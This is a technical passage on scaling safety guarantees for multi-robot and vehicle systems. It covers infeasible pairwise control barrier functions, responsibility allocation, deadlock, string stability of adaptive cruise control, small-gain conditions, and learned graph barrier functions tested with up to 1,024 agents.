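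In the alley, all three barrier functions are positive at the start, including the one for the two outer cars. Now put the outer cars 1.5 m from the middle one, still moving at 2 m/s. Both of its barriers are then exactly zero, and the constraints are

$$u_{\text{mid}} - u_{\text{left}} \ge 4, \qquad u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{mid}} \ge 4.$$

Each pair's constraint can be satisfied on its own. Adding the constraints cancels the middle car's input and leaves $u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{left}} \ge 8$, but the outer cars can make this difference at most 4. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even if a central computer chooses every car's input.

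The pairwise constraints can conflict here only because the inputs are limited. With unlimited motors, robots on an open floor could always satisfy every pairwise constraint by accelerating away from a common point, each in proportion to its distance from that point. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a related result for general systems without input limits: constraints that act on linearly independent directions of the input are always compatible.

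A designer can leave a safety margin by having the barrier functions use only a fraction θ of each robot's true acceleration, but no fixed margin works for fleets of every size. Wu and colleagues prove that a chain of more than 1 + 1/θ robots still has states in which every barrier is positive and a collision is unavoidable. With θ = 1/2, four robots are enough, and with θ = 1/10, twelve. The margin fails in longer chains because, if every gap in a chain of m robots closes at speed σ, the two end robots approach each other at (m − 1)σ, and the robots between them cannot slow this down.

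### Splitting the responsibility

When each robot computes its own input, each pair must split its constraint, usually equally. Robot i enforces $n^{\top}u_i \ge r/2$ and robot j enforces $-n^{\top}u_j \ge r/2$. Adding the two gives the full constraint, and neither robot needs the other's input. If the robots differ, each can take a share in proportion to its braking ability.

If one robot does not brake as expected, the pair needs more distance to avoid a collision. Two cars that approach each other at a combined 2 m/s need 0.5 m if both brake at 2 m/s², but 1 m if only one does. When the other agent is a person, Wu and colleagues give the robot the whole responsibility for avoiding a collision and assume that the person may accelerate towards it. If a drone can brake at 2 m/s² and the person can accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the drone can rely on a relative deceleration of only 1.5 m/s², compared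 with 4 m/s² between two such drones, so at the same closing speed it has to start braking at 2.7 times the distance.

A fixed split can also fail even when a joint solution exists. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one drone flies at 1 m/s towards a second, hovering drone, and a person stands on the far side of the second. The equal split requires the hovering drone to accelerate towards the person at 0.5 m/s² or more, but the constraint for the person requires it to accelerate away from them at 0.3 m/s² or more. A central computer would assign all the braking to the moving drone.

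In their simulated warehouse, eight robots carry loads and patrol among four people who ignore them. Some joint input satisfied every constraint at 94.4% of the 78,837 visited states, and every robot could also solve its own quadratic program at 92.4% of them. So most of the failures came from the pairwise barriers themselves, and about two percentage points came from splitting the problem among the robots.

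At least one safety distance was violated in 22% of the 40-second runs. With 32 robots on four times the floor area, the figure was 70%. Four independent warehouses, each with the 22% rate, would together give 63%, so most of the increase may come from having more places where something can go wrong. All 466 violations that Wu and colleagues traced began within a second of a conflict, meaning a set of constraints that a robot could satisfy individually but not together. The conflicts arose mostly when people closed in on a drone or on a robot with a hazardous load, so the figures are less informative about fleets that operate without people nearby.

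A standard solver reports only that the constraints have no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute how far the constraints are from having one. They give each constraint k a weight $\lambda_k$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and define the feasibility reserve

$$M = \min_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_i \max_{u_i} \sum_k \lambda_k G_{ki} u_i - \sum_k \lambda_k r_k\Big],$$

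where $G_{ki}u_i$ is agent i's contribution to constraint k. The term with the maximum is what the motors can supply, and the term with $r_k$ is what the constraints demand. A joint input exists exactly when M is non-negative. In the alley with 1.5 m gaps, equal weights give a supply of 2 and a demand of 4, so M is −2.

For the usual constructions, tuning the gain γ changes the demand but never the supply. According to the formula, stronger brakes on the outer cars would increase the supply, but a stronger motor in the middle car would not, because that car's contributions cancel. In 94% of 52 unsolvable cases, relaxing an interaction the method identified restored a solution.

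Sah and Keshavan also choose the split that makes the worst-off agent's margin as large as possible. In 320 paired simulations, this cut the share of control steps without a solution from about 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160. The remaining violations may occur partly because M describes a single instant, and a joint input that exists now may not exist a second later. Choosing the split also requires a joint computation, because it depends on every agent's margin.

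Others learn the split from data. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes the split as how far each agent will deviate from its desired input to satisfy a shared constraint. The paper notes that larger groups are often broken up into pairs, with only the least safe pair considered. This saves computation, but it is also why the three-vehicle baseline of Chen and colleagues failed.

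### Priorities and spacing

Assigning priorities settles which robot in each pair is responsible for avoiding the other. This does not restore feasibility by itself, because the lowest-ranked of N robots has to react to the other N − 1 at once. Priorities do help in sequential path planning, but they disadvantage the low-ranked robots, and every robot then has to keep to its planned path.

Spacing rules can ensure that one manoeuvre is safe for all the robots together. Suppose each robot keeps free the entire stretch it would need for an emergency stop, and no two stretches come within D of each other. If all the robots brake fully at once, each stays inside its own stretch, so full braking is a permitted joint input however many robots there are. The cars in the alley example break this rule from the start, because each outer car's stretch ends 0.7 m from the middle car.

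The spacing rule is most restrictive for vehicles that travel together. Two cars at 20 m/s with equally good brakes can follow each other closely and still stop safely if they brake together. The rule nevertheless requires the follower to keep its full stopping distance free, which is 40 m when braking at 5 m/s². Aircraft that cannot stop in the air need a different shared manoeuvre, such as circling in reserved airspace.

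More cautious robots also get less work done. When Wu and colleagues had their robots treat every load as hazardous and keep it further from people, the share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 16%, but the robots made only 66% as many ordinary deliveries. A less drastic option is to train the robots to stay out of conflicts. Using a learned policy with the same filter reduced the number of quadratic programs without a solution by 18% to 41%, depending on the scenario. The share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 12% for eight robots, but only from 70% to 65% for 32.

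### Deadlock

If every robot brakes, the robots avoid collisions but none reaches its destination. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) defines a deadlock, for robots whose corridors cross, as a state in which all speeds and inputs are zero and no robot has cleared the crossing. This state satisfies every safety constraint. Garg and colleagues list guarantees that combine safety with liveness among the field's open problems.

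Robots can also keep moving without reaching their targets. In an eight-vehicle simulation by Chen and colleagues with the pairwise baseline, two vehicles alternated between avoiding each other and turning back toward their targets, and drifted further from those targets as they did so. The integer program's joint assignment resolved the same scenario. Over the 200 runs for each group size, a larger share of vehicles succeeded with the joint assignment than with the pairwise rule. A vehicle counted as successful only if it reached its target and never entered a danger zone, so this measure does not show how much of the gain was in arrivals alone. With learned barrier functions that depend only on nearby agents, fewer agents also reach their goals as the space becomes more crowded.

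The everyday remedy is right of way. Rostomyan and colleagues build it into the cost function of a central quadratic program. Let $u_m < 0$ be the strongest braking, and let $q_{12}$ and $q_{21}$ be two entries of a "yielding matrix" chosen by the designer. For two robots, the cost includes the term

$$u_m (q_{12} - q_{21})(u_1 - u_2).$$

If $q_{12}$ is smaller than $q_{21}$, the factor in front of $(u_1 - u_2)$ is positive, so minimising the cost makes robot 1 accelerate less than robot 2. Robot 1 begins to yield before any safety constraint takes effect, and two otherwise identical robots no longer do the same thing. For N robots, one can derive conditions on the matrix and on the robots' ordinary controllers under which no deadlock state exists. Because yielding is a preference and not a fixed crossing order, the order can change when a robot breaks down. Under a fixed order, every robot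 behind the broken one would wait.

Their guarantee covers only identical robots that drive along fixed straight corridors, obey one central computer and use the crossing one at a time. The method may relax the barrier condition so that the quadratic program always has a solution, and it then needs a wider safety margin to compensate. Some relaxation remains however heavily the designer penalises it, because braking is limited. The method also merges all pairwise conditions into a single smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. At a fixed degree of smoothing, the gap between this function and the smallest condition can grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a larger fleet may have to avoid more states that are in fact safe.

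## How disturbances and model errors grow through coupled agents

Cars in a line pass disturbances on to one another, unlike robots on a shared floor. When the first car brakes, the second has to react, then the third, and each reaction may be a little stronger or weaker than the one before. The ratio between successive reactions largely determines whether a controller that works for five cars also works for fifty.

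Input-to-state stability describes how strongly a system reacts to disturbances. The effect of the starting state must die out, and the deviation that remains must be in proportion to the disturbance:

$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, k) + \mu\Big(\sup_{j<k} |d_j|\Big).$$

Here x is the deviation from the desired state and d is the disturbance. The function β falls to zero as k grows, and μ increases from μ(0) = 0. If μ(r) = γr, the constant γ is called the gain. For example, the system $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + d_k$ has a gain of 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A disturbance of at most 0.1 can eventually move the state by at most 1.

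### Stable at every length, but not uniformly

Suppose each car copies the speed deviation of the car ahead, multiplied by 1.02. If the leader slows by 1 m/s, the hundredth follower slows by 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2 m/s. With a factor of 0.98, it slows by only 0.13 m/s. A chain of N followers is input-to-state stable in both cases, since 1.02 to the power N is finite for any fixed N. But with the factor 1.02, no single bound on the amplification holds for every N. A test with ten followers would hardly reveal the problem, because the last car would slow by 1.2 m/s with a factor of 1.02 and 0.8 m/s with a factor of 0.98.

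String stability requires a bound that does not depend on the length of the chain. Many engineers use a stricter version, in which the disturbance may not grow from any car to the next. *Scalability in nonlinear network systems affected by delays and disturbances* (2020) defines a counterpart for general networks, called scalable input-to-state stability. In discrete time it reads

$$\max_i |x_{i,k}| \le \beta\Big(\max_i |x_{i,0}|, k\Big) + \mu\Big(\max_i \sup_j |d_{i,j}|\Big),$$

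with the same β and μ for every N. An operator can then add agents without weakening the bound for those already there.

### Constant spacing and time gaps

Cars that see only the car ahead cannot achieve string stability at a constant spacing. A common model of cruise control shows why. Let the follower accelerate at

$$\dot v_i = k_1(D_i - \eta - \tau v_i) + k_2(v_{i-1} - v_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the gap, η the desired gap at standstill, τ the time gap, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ positive constants. With τ = 0 the car tries to hold the same distance at every speed. If the speed of the car ahead oscillates at angular frequency ω, the follower's speed settles into the same rhythm, with the amplitude multiplied by

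$$|T(\omega)| = \sqrt{\frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_1\tau + k_2)^2\omega^2}}.$$

For τ = 0, this factor exceeds 1 whenever ω² is between 0 and 2k₁. Slow oscillations therefore grow from car to car, whatever the values of the two constants. Swaroop and Hedrick analysed such limits in the 1990s. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick later proved that, for identical cars, no linear controller that acts only on the spacing to the car ahead can avoid them.

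A time gap offers a way out. The factor stays at or below 1 at every frequency exactly when

$$k_1\tau^2 + 2k_2\tau \ge 2.$$

This spacing takes up more road, since the distance between cars now grows with speed. The other remedy is radio communication, which lets cars respond to more than the car ahead and can make small gaps workable.

### Tests of commercial cruise control

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makes. A lead car drove speed profiles while the test car followed under adaptive cruise control, and GPS receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles. Because the control software is secret, they fitted the model above, with an added sensor delay, to each car's behaviour and analysed the fitted model. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest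 and longest following settings.

The fitted values fall well short of the limit. Even without the delay, the left-hand side of the condition is between 0.30 and 0.90 for every car and setting, but stability requires at least 2. One sedan at its closest setting had k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and a time gap of 0.82 s. With those constants, it would need a gap of about 2.5 s to reach 2. At its longest setting the gap was 2.05 s, but the constants were lower, so the left-hand side reached only 0.74.

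A fitted linear model is indirect evidence, so Gunter and colleagues also drove seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car, all set to the closest following distance. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one in front, and the last lost about 25 mph, which took it below the system's minimum operating speed and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed grew by an average of 23% per car, more than the fitted model had predicted. This sedan was the only car model they tested in a long line.

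Other tests gave mostly similar results. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review, describes a test in which five cars from four manufacturers showed clear signs of string instability. It also describes a study in which short time gaps were unstable and longer ones promoted stability, as the formula predicts. In the seven-car study, however, even the longest settings, fitted at 1.7 to 2.1 s, were too short for string stability. Gunter and colleagues add that cruise control may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do.

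### The small-gain condition

In a line where each car responds only to the one ahead, a disturbance travels one way. In other networks it can return to the agent where it started and be amplified again. Let $e_i$ be agent i's largest deviation during a run that starts from the desired state, $\gamma_{ij}$ the gain from agent j's deviation to agent i's, and $d_i$ the deviation that agent i's own disturbance could cause by itself. Then

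$$e_i \le \sum_{j \ne i} \gamma_{ij} e_j + d_i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e \le \Gamma e + d,$$

with Γ the matrix of gains. Substituting the right-hand side into itself repeatedly gives

$$e \le d + \Gamma d + \Gamma^2 d + \dots + \Gamma^m d + \Gamma^{m+1} e.$$

Each further term is the disturbance after it has crossed one more link. If the spectral radius of Γ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below one, the powers of Γ shrink to zero and the sum converges to

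$$e \le (I - \Gamma)^{-1} d.$$

This is the linear small-gain condition. The argument works only if e is finite, which is true of any finite run, and the resulting bound does not depend on the run's length. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) covers the nonlinear case, where gains are functions instead of numbers.

How strict the condition becomes as N grows depends on which agents influence which. If every agent affects every other with the same gain γ, the spectral radius is γ(N − 1), so γ must be below 1/(N − 1). Drones that carry one load together come close to this case. If the agents form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, the spectral radius is 2γ for any N. The table uses γ = 0.1 and a disturbance of size 1 at every agent.

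| N | Largest deviation, all-to-all | Largest deviation, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 11 | no bound | 1.25 |
| 100 | no bound | 1.25 |

Eleven agents may be stable even when the calculation gives no bound. A gain measures the size of an influence but not its sign, so influences that cancel in reality add up in the calculation. The condition is sufficient but often pessimistic, and more so with many links.

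The small-gain condition can also be too weak. In the one-way chain with the factor 1.02, the only non-zero entries of Γ lie just below the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues are zero. The condition therefore holds at every N, yet the disturbance still grows sevenfold over a hundred cars. A bound that is the same for every N requires a stronger condition, such as a limit on the row sums of Γ. If the gains acting on each agent add up to at most 1 − ε, the largest deviation is at most the largest $d_i$ divided by ε, however many agents there are.

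*On the design of scalable networks rejecting first order disturbances* (2022) uses a similar condition in continuous time, in which each agent's own tendency to return to its target must outweigh the sum of its couplings by a fixed margin. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) instead analyses networks with infinitely many agents as a stand-in for very large ones, because stability can deteriorate as agents join.

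### Vector Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability, zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing as the system moves. A vector Lyapunov function consists of one such function $V_i$ per agent, which depends only on that agent's state. It may rise for a while if the neighbours' functions are large. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, require

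$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \sum_{j} \gamma_{ij} V_j(x_{j,k}) + \psi |d_{i,k}|, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where the sums run over agent i and its neighbours. Let V(k) be the largest of the $V_i$ at step k. Every term in the first sum is at most $\gamma_{ij}V(k)$, so V(k + 1) is at most (1 − ε)V(k) plus ψ times the largest disturbance. Repeating this step gives

$$V(k) \le (1-\varepsilon)^k V(0) + \frac{\psi}{\varepsilon} \max_{i,\,m<k} |d_{i,m}|.$$

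N does not appear in the result. If all agents' functions also have the same upper and lower bounds in terms of |x|, the result is scalable input-to-state stability.

This is the small-gain idea in another form. Suppose an agent's row has a weight of 0.7 on the agent itself and 0.2 on one neighbour. If the neighbour's function stays at some level and nothing else disturbs the agent, the agent's own function settles at no more than 0.2/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67 times that level, so 0.67 acts as the gain of the link.

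The decomposition also helps with the exponential growth of computation. The number of neurons a network needs to approximate an arbitrary smooth function of n state variables grows exponentially with n. Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, proves that under a suitable small-gain condition there is a Lyapunov function that is a sum of functions of small subsystems, so the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows only polynomially. His numerical examples go up to ten dimensions. The theorem bounds the network's size but not the time needed for training or verification. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, likewise learn one certificate per subsystem.

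### Model errors as disturbances

A learned model is never exact. If $\hat f_i$ is the learned model of agent i, the true next state is $\hat f_i$ plus an error $w_i$, which enters the inequalities above in the same way as a gust of wind. A gust may hit one car for a few seconds, but every agent has a model error, and it may last for the whole run.

Suppose the model error at each car can change that car's speed by up to 0.1 m/s, and the effects of errors at all the cars ahead add to this deviation. With a gain of 0.98 per car, the hundredth car may deviate by up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98⁹⁹) = 4.3 m/s, and no car deviates by more than 5 m/s, however long the line is. With a gain of exactly 1, the bound at the hundredth car is 10 m/s, and with 1.02 it is 31 m/s. The total deviation therefore stays bounded as N grows if the row sums stay below one by a margin that does not shrink as N grows,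 and the error per agent does not grow with N.

The error bound also holds only in the region that the data cover. If the data cover deviations of up to 3 m/s, the calculated deviation for a gain of 0.98 exceeds that limit at the 46th car, so the proof covers only the first 45. A gain of 0.9 would keep every car's deviation within 1 m/s.

A model that misjudges how strongly a car reacts to the one ahead can do more harm than a constant push, because the error grows with the deviation and so adds to the gain. If the model predicts a factor of 0.98 but may be wrong by 4% of the deviation ahead, the true factor could be 1.02. When the gain is near one, a small model error can therefore determine whether the line is string stable.

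Zhou and colleagues build the error into the certificate. They check the inequality for the learned model with an extra margin δ subtracted from the right-hand side, where

$$\delta_i \ge L_V\Big(\hat e_i + \tfrac12 (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,|\Delta|\Big).$$

Here $\hat e_i$ is the largest error found on a grid of test points, |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell, and the L's bound how steeply the certificate, the true dynamics and the model can change. The second term covers the states between grid points, and keeping it small can take a very large grid. For a car whose model has five inputs, each scaled to the range from 0 to 1, and with both dynamics constants at 1.5, keeping that term below 0.01 takes about 4 × 10¹² grid points. This number depends on the neighbourhood, not on N. The designer must also know $L_f$ in advance, even though the true dynamics it describes are unknown.

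The inequality also fails at the equilibrium with no disturbance for any positive margin δ, because its right-hand side equals −δ there and a Lyapunov function cannot be negative. A check would have to exclude a small region around the equilibrium, where one can hope to prove only that deviations stay small.

### Learned controllers with bounded gains

Zhou and colleagues train the certificates and the controllers together, and retrain them on any counterexample that a verification program finds. Identical cars can share a certificate, so training and verification took about 18 minutes for a simulated platoon of 50 automated and human-driven cars. When every car was treated separately, the same process had not finished after four hours.

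They then made the speed oscillate once every 15 seconds and measured the largest ratio of one car's speed deviation to that of the car ahead.

| Controller | Amplitude 4 m/s | Amplitude 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned controller | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Certificates as in Zhang and colleagues | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

The original controller looks almost neutral at the smaller amplitude and fails badly at the larger one. A nonlinear controller has no single gain, so testing it with small disturbances doesn't show how it responds to large ones. This is a good reason to verify the whole operating range. However, these results come from simulations that use a standard car-following model for the human drivers, so the guarantee for mixed traffic depends on how accurate that model is.

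Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, leave a conventional controller in place and add a learned correction. The correction comes from a recurrent equilibrium network, a type of neural network whose gain a designer can cap by restricting its weights. If the conventional loop has gain $\gamma_d$ from disturbance to state and the learned part has gain $\gamma_m$, a single car is stable when $\gamma_d\gamma_m < 1$, and its deviation is at most

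$$\frac{\gamma_d(1+\gamma_m)}{1 - \gamma_d\gamma_m}$$

times the disturbance that remains. With $\gamma_d$ = 2 and $\gamma_m$ = 0.25 this factor is 5, compared with 2 for the conventional controller alone. The learned part thus weakens the guarantee even if it improves ordinary performance.

The gain cannot be required to stay below one for a whole platoon. When the leader permanently changes speed, every follower ends up at the new speed, so the gain for that change is exactly one. The proof allows the gain to approach one only for very slow changes, and shows that a disturbance entering n cars further ahead has an effect of at most a constant times $n^{-3/2}$. Summed over all n, these terms come to about 2.6 times the constant, so the bound does not depend on the platoon's length. The proof also sets a further limit on $\gamma_m$. The theorem measures disturbances by their total energy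 over time, which must be finite, so it does not cover an error that fluctuates forever. It also assumes that the motors deliver every commanded force.

Delgado and colleagues tested the controller on one leader and two followers, all small vehicles with a nominal mass of 4 kg. The learned correction reduced the first follower's typical speed error by 33% and its spacing error by 41%. For the second follower, the reductions were 30% and 12%. The second follower's spacing error was 37% smaller than the first's without the correction, but only 7% smaller with it. The correction helped the second follower less, but two followers are too few to tell how well it would work for a tenth. The paper does not report the gains needed to check whether the test vehicles met the platoon condition.

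### The 2022 highway test

A few automated cars may be able to calm traffic in which every other driver amplifies disturbances. Gains along a chain multiply, so 24 drivers who each amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.02 together amplify it by 1.61, and one car ahead of them with a gain of 0.62 would cancel that amplification. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes controllers trained in a similar arrangement for Interstate 24 near Nashville. The simulated platoon typically had a leader that replayed a trajectory recorded on that highway, followed by one learning car and then 24 human-driver models. The training used random 50-second pieces of four trajectories, all chosen because they contained stop-and-go waves.

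The road test took place in the week of 14 November 2022. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team ran 100 cars with supervising drivers during five morning rush hours, and tried both model-based controllers and controllers developed with AI tools. Nearly 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the surrounding traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) calls this the largest field test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles as of 2023, and describes the learned controllers as scaled-up single-agent methods.

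The clearest published result comes from a controller that used an explicit feedback law and was not trained. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) found that a single car with this controller, driving in one of four lanes, reduced both speed oscillations and speed differences between vehicles. The 2025 journal version, which has the same title, presents this as experimental evidence that one automated car can dissipate stop-and-go waves in real traffic. The result supports the idea of cancelling amplification with a few cars, but it provides little evidence about the learned controllers.

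*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a blog post by Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This figure is best treated as provisional because traffic varies from morning to morning and the controllers' effect is hard to isolate on an open road.

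## Learned local barrier functions used with any number of agents

Cars in a line can share one learned certificate because every car has exactly one car ahead of it. Robots on a shared floor have no such fixed arrangement, and the number near any one robot can change within seconds. A graph control barrier function is a single function that every robot evaluates on whatever it currently senses nearby. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one in simulation with eight agents and then used it, without retraining, with up to 1,024. They also proved that one such function can certify a group of any size if certain conditions hold, but they did not verify that their trained network meets those conditions.

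This approach builds on the neural barrier certificates that Qin and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which agents learn a local barrier function together with a controller. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, objected that those certificates do not distinguish other controlled robots from obstacles. Without that distinction, a robot is either too cautious around other robots or runs into obstacles because it expects them to cooperate. Their first graph barrier function made the distinction and, after training with 16 agents, still had a success rate above 50% with more than 1,000. But its safety theorem held only for a fixed number of agents. The theorem also required the function to be positive at every collision-free state, which is impossible for a valid barrier function if acceleration is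 limited.

### One function for every neighbourhood

In GCBF+, all agents have the same dynamics. Each senses everything within a radius R, and no two may come within 2r of each other. Let $h_i$ be the value of the shared function h for agent i, computed from the states of that agent and its neighbours, which are other agents and the points where the agent's laser rays hit obstacles. The function h is a graph control barrier function if it meets two conditions.

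- There is a policy, within the limits of the motors, under which $\dot h_i \ge -\alpha(h_i)$ for every agent in every joint state.
- Anything at distance R or more has no influence. Leaving it out does not change $h_i$, and the slope of $h_i$ with respect to its state is zero.

The second condition prevents jumps when a neighbour comes into range. One way to satisfy it is to build h as

$$h_i = \xi_1\Big(\sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\,\xi_2(x_i, x_j)\Big),$$

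where $\xi_2$ describes a neighbour, $\xi_1$ turns the weighted sum into one number, and the weight w falls smoothly to zero at distance R. For example, w could be $(1 - d^2/R^2)^2$ for a neighbour at distance d. With R = 0.5, the weight is 0.56 at a distance of 0.25, 0.04 at 0.45 and zero at 0.5, where its slope is zero too.

Let $C_N$ be the set of joint states of $N$ agents in which $h_i \ge 0$ for every agent $i$, and suppose that $C_N$ contains no collisions for any $N$. By the theorem, a group of any size that starts in $C_N$ stays in it if the agents' inputs satisfy the barrier inequality and vary smoothly enough.

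While an agent's neighbours stay the same, the proof uses the ordinary barrier argument to show that $h_i$ cannot become negative. Neighbours enter or leave only at distance R, where they have no influence, so $h_i$ is still non-negative after the change and the same argument applies until the next one. The proof does not depend on N, because each inequality concerns one neighbourhood, and only a limited number of robots fit into a neighbourhood without colliding.

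A function of the whole neighbourhood can also represent conflicts that pairwise functions miss. In the alley with three cars, all pairwise barriers were positive although a collision was inevitable. A valid graph barrier function takes both outer cars as inputs and would have to be negative for at least one of the cars. Graph barrier functions also need only one constraint per agent, so 1,024 agents have 1,024 constraints, compared with 523,776 for all pairs.

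The theorem does not show that a useful function exists. If h is negative for every crowded neighbourhood, $C_N$ is empty once the floor is full enough. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to no starting state.

### Training the function and the policy

Zhang and colleagues represent h with a graph neural network. Each agent, goal and laser hit is a node, and each edge carries information such as relative position and velocity. One small network turns each edge into a list of 128 numbers, another gives each list a weight (its attention), and a third computes $h_i$ from the weighted sum. Because the lists are summed, the graph neural network accepts any number of neighbours in any order. A second graph neural network with the same structure computes a correction to a simple controller that steers towards the goal.

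Training minimises a loss for each agent,

$$0.2\sum_{\text{all}} [\gamma - \dot h_i - \alpha h_i]_+ + \sum_{\text{safe}} [\gamma - h_i]_+ + \sum_{\text{unsafe}} [\gamma + h_i]_+ + \eta\,\|\pi_i - \pi_{\text{QP},i}\|,$$

where $[z]_+$ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise, γ = 0.02 is a small margin, and η weights the last term. The first term penalises states where the barrier inequality fails or barely holds. The next two push h above zero at states labelled safe and below zero at states labelled unsafe.

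The last term trains the policy to stay close to $\pi_{\text{QP}}$, the input that a central quadratic program computes from the current version of h. Earlier methods used the goal-seeking controller as the target instead. That controller does not account for collisions, so the control term conflicted with the safety terms. With $\pi_{\text{QP}}$ as the target, all the terms can reach zero together. The quadratic program requires every agent's state, but the agents use it only during training.

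The labels come from simulating the current policy forward. A state is labeled unsafe if the agent is in a collision, and safe if the policy avoids collisions for the next T steps. Other states get no label. For all vehicle types with limited acceleration, T is 32 steps of 0.03 s each, or just under one second.

A short look-ahead can produce wrong labels. Suppose the wall robot, which can brake at 2 m/s², is moving at 4 m/s and is 3.5 m from the wall. It needs 4 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even with full braking. But the collision happens after 1.3 seconds, so a one-second simulation would label the robot's state safe. In the GCBF+ simulations this error was probably small, since the results hardly changed for T between 8 and 32, although the safety rate dropped at T = 4.

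### Whether the trained network meets the theorem's conditions

The barrier inequality must hold at every state, but training checks it only at sampled ones. Suppose a test of 300,000 fresh, independent states after training found no violations. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.001% of such states would then violate it. A single test run with 1,024 agents and 4,096 time steps passes through 4.2 million agent states, so this result would still be compatible with about 42 violations per run. Most might be harmless, but the proof holds only if there are none.

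Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification of the learned networks is difficult, "if not impossible". Much of the difficulty comes from the size of a neighbourhood. The derivative of $h_i$ depends on the neighbours' inputs, and each neighbour chooses its input according to its own neighbours, so the inequality for one agent can depend on everything within 2R. In the planar simulations, R is 0.5 and agents must stay 0.1 apart. Comparing areas gives upper bounds of 120 other agents within R and 440 within 2R. Each vehicle of most of these types has at least four state variables, whereas the bound-propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues certified systems with two to four variables in total. A single successful verification would cover fleets of every size, but the problem to be verified would be very large.

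Training also covers only a small part of these neighbourhoods. With eight agents in training, an agent can have at most seven others in range. On the 4 × 4 training area, an agent placed at random has about 0.3 on average. In the most crowded planar tests, with 1,024 agents on an 8 × 8 area, the average is about 12. The network therefore has to extrapolate to neighbourhoods unlike any it was trained on, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will do so correctly.

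The condition that distant agents have no influence holds only approximately. The attention weights come from a softmax function, which makes every weight greater than zero. Zhang and colleagues plotted the trained weights and found that they approach zero near R, although the loss contains no term for this. The proof also assumes that sensed points on obstacles move continuously, but when a robot passes the corner of a box, the point where a laser ray lands can jump from the box to whatever is behind it.

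The motors must also always be able to satisfy the inequality. When the quadratic program has no solution during training, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint and add a penalty for doing so. If the barrier loss reaches zero, the program has a solution at the sampled states, but it may not have one elsewhere. In operation, the agents apply the policy network's output without solving the program or checking the inequality, so nothing corrects an output that violates it.

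Finally, the guarantee applies only if every agent follows the same policy. During training, the gradients also pass through the neighbours' controllers, so each agent learns to rely on the others' reactions. Zhang and colleagues say this is why their method did better than a predictive controller that assumed its neighbours would hold their velocity.

### Results with up to 1,024 agents

The main simulations used five vehicle models, ranging from points that set their own velocity to a realistic model of a small drone. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues ran three separately trained policies from 32 random starts each, for a total of 96 runs. They report the share of agents that never collide during a run (the safety rate), the share that reach their goals (the reaching rate), and the share that do both (the success rate).

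At N = 1,024, a safety rate of 99% means that about ten agents collide in each run. The simulated agents also continue unaffected after a collision, whereas real robots would leave wreckage for the others to avoid.

For more than 1,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate of over 80%, which would still allow up to about 200 agents to collide in a run. They only plot the rates for each N. Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, retrained GCBF+ for simulated quadrotors and published the numbers. They trained it with eight drones and tested it in a cube of fixed size without obstacles, with 50 runs for each number of drones. The last column of the table is calculated from the safety rate.

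| Drones | Drones per unit volume | Safety rate | Reaching rate | Success rate | Collided drones per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 96.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 2 |
| 128 | 2 | 93.6% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 8 |
| 256 | 4 | 88.8% | 98.7% | 87.7% | 29 |
| 512 | 8 | 77.8% | 96.2% | 74.5% | 114 |

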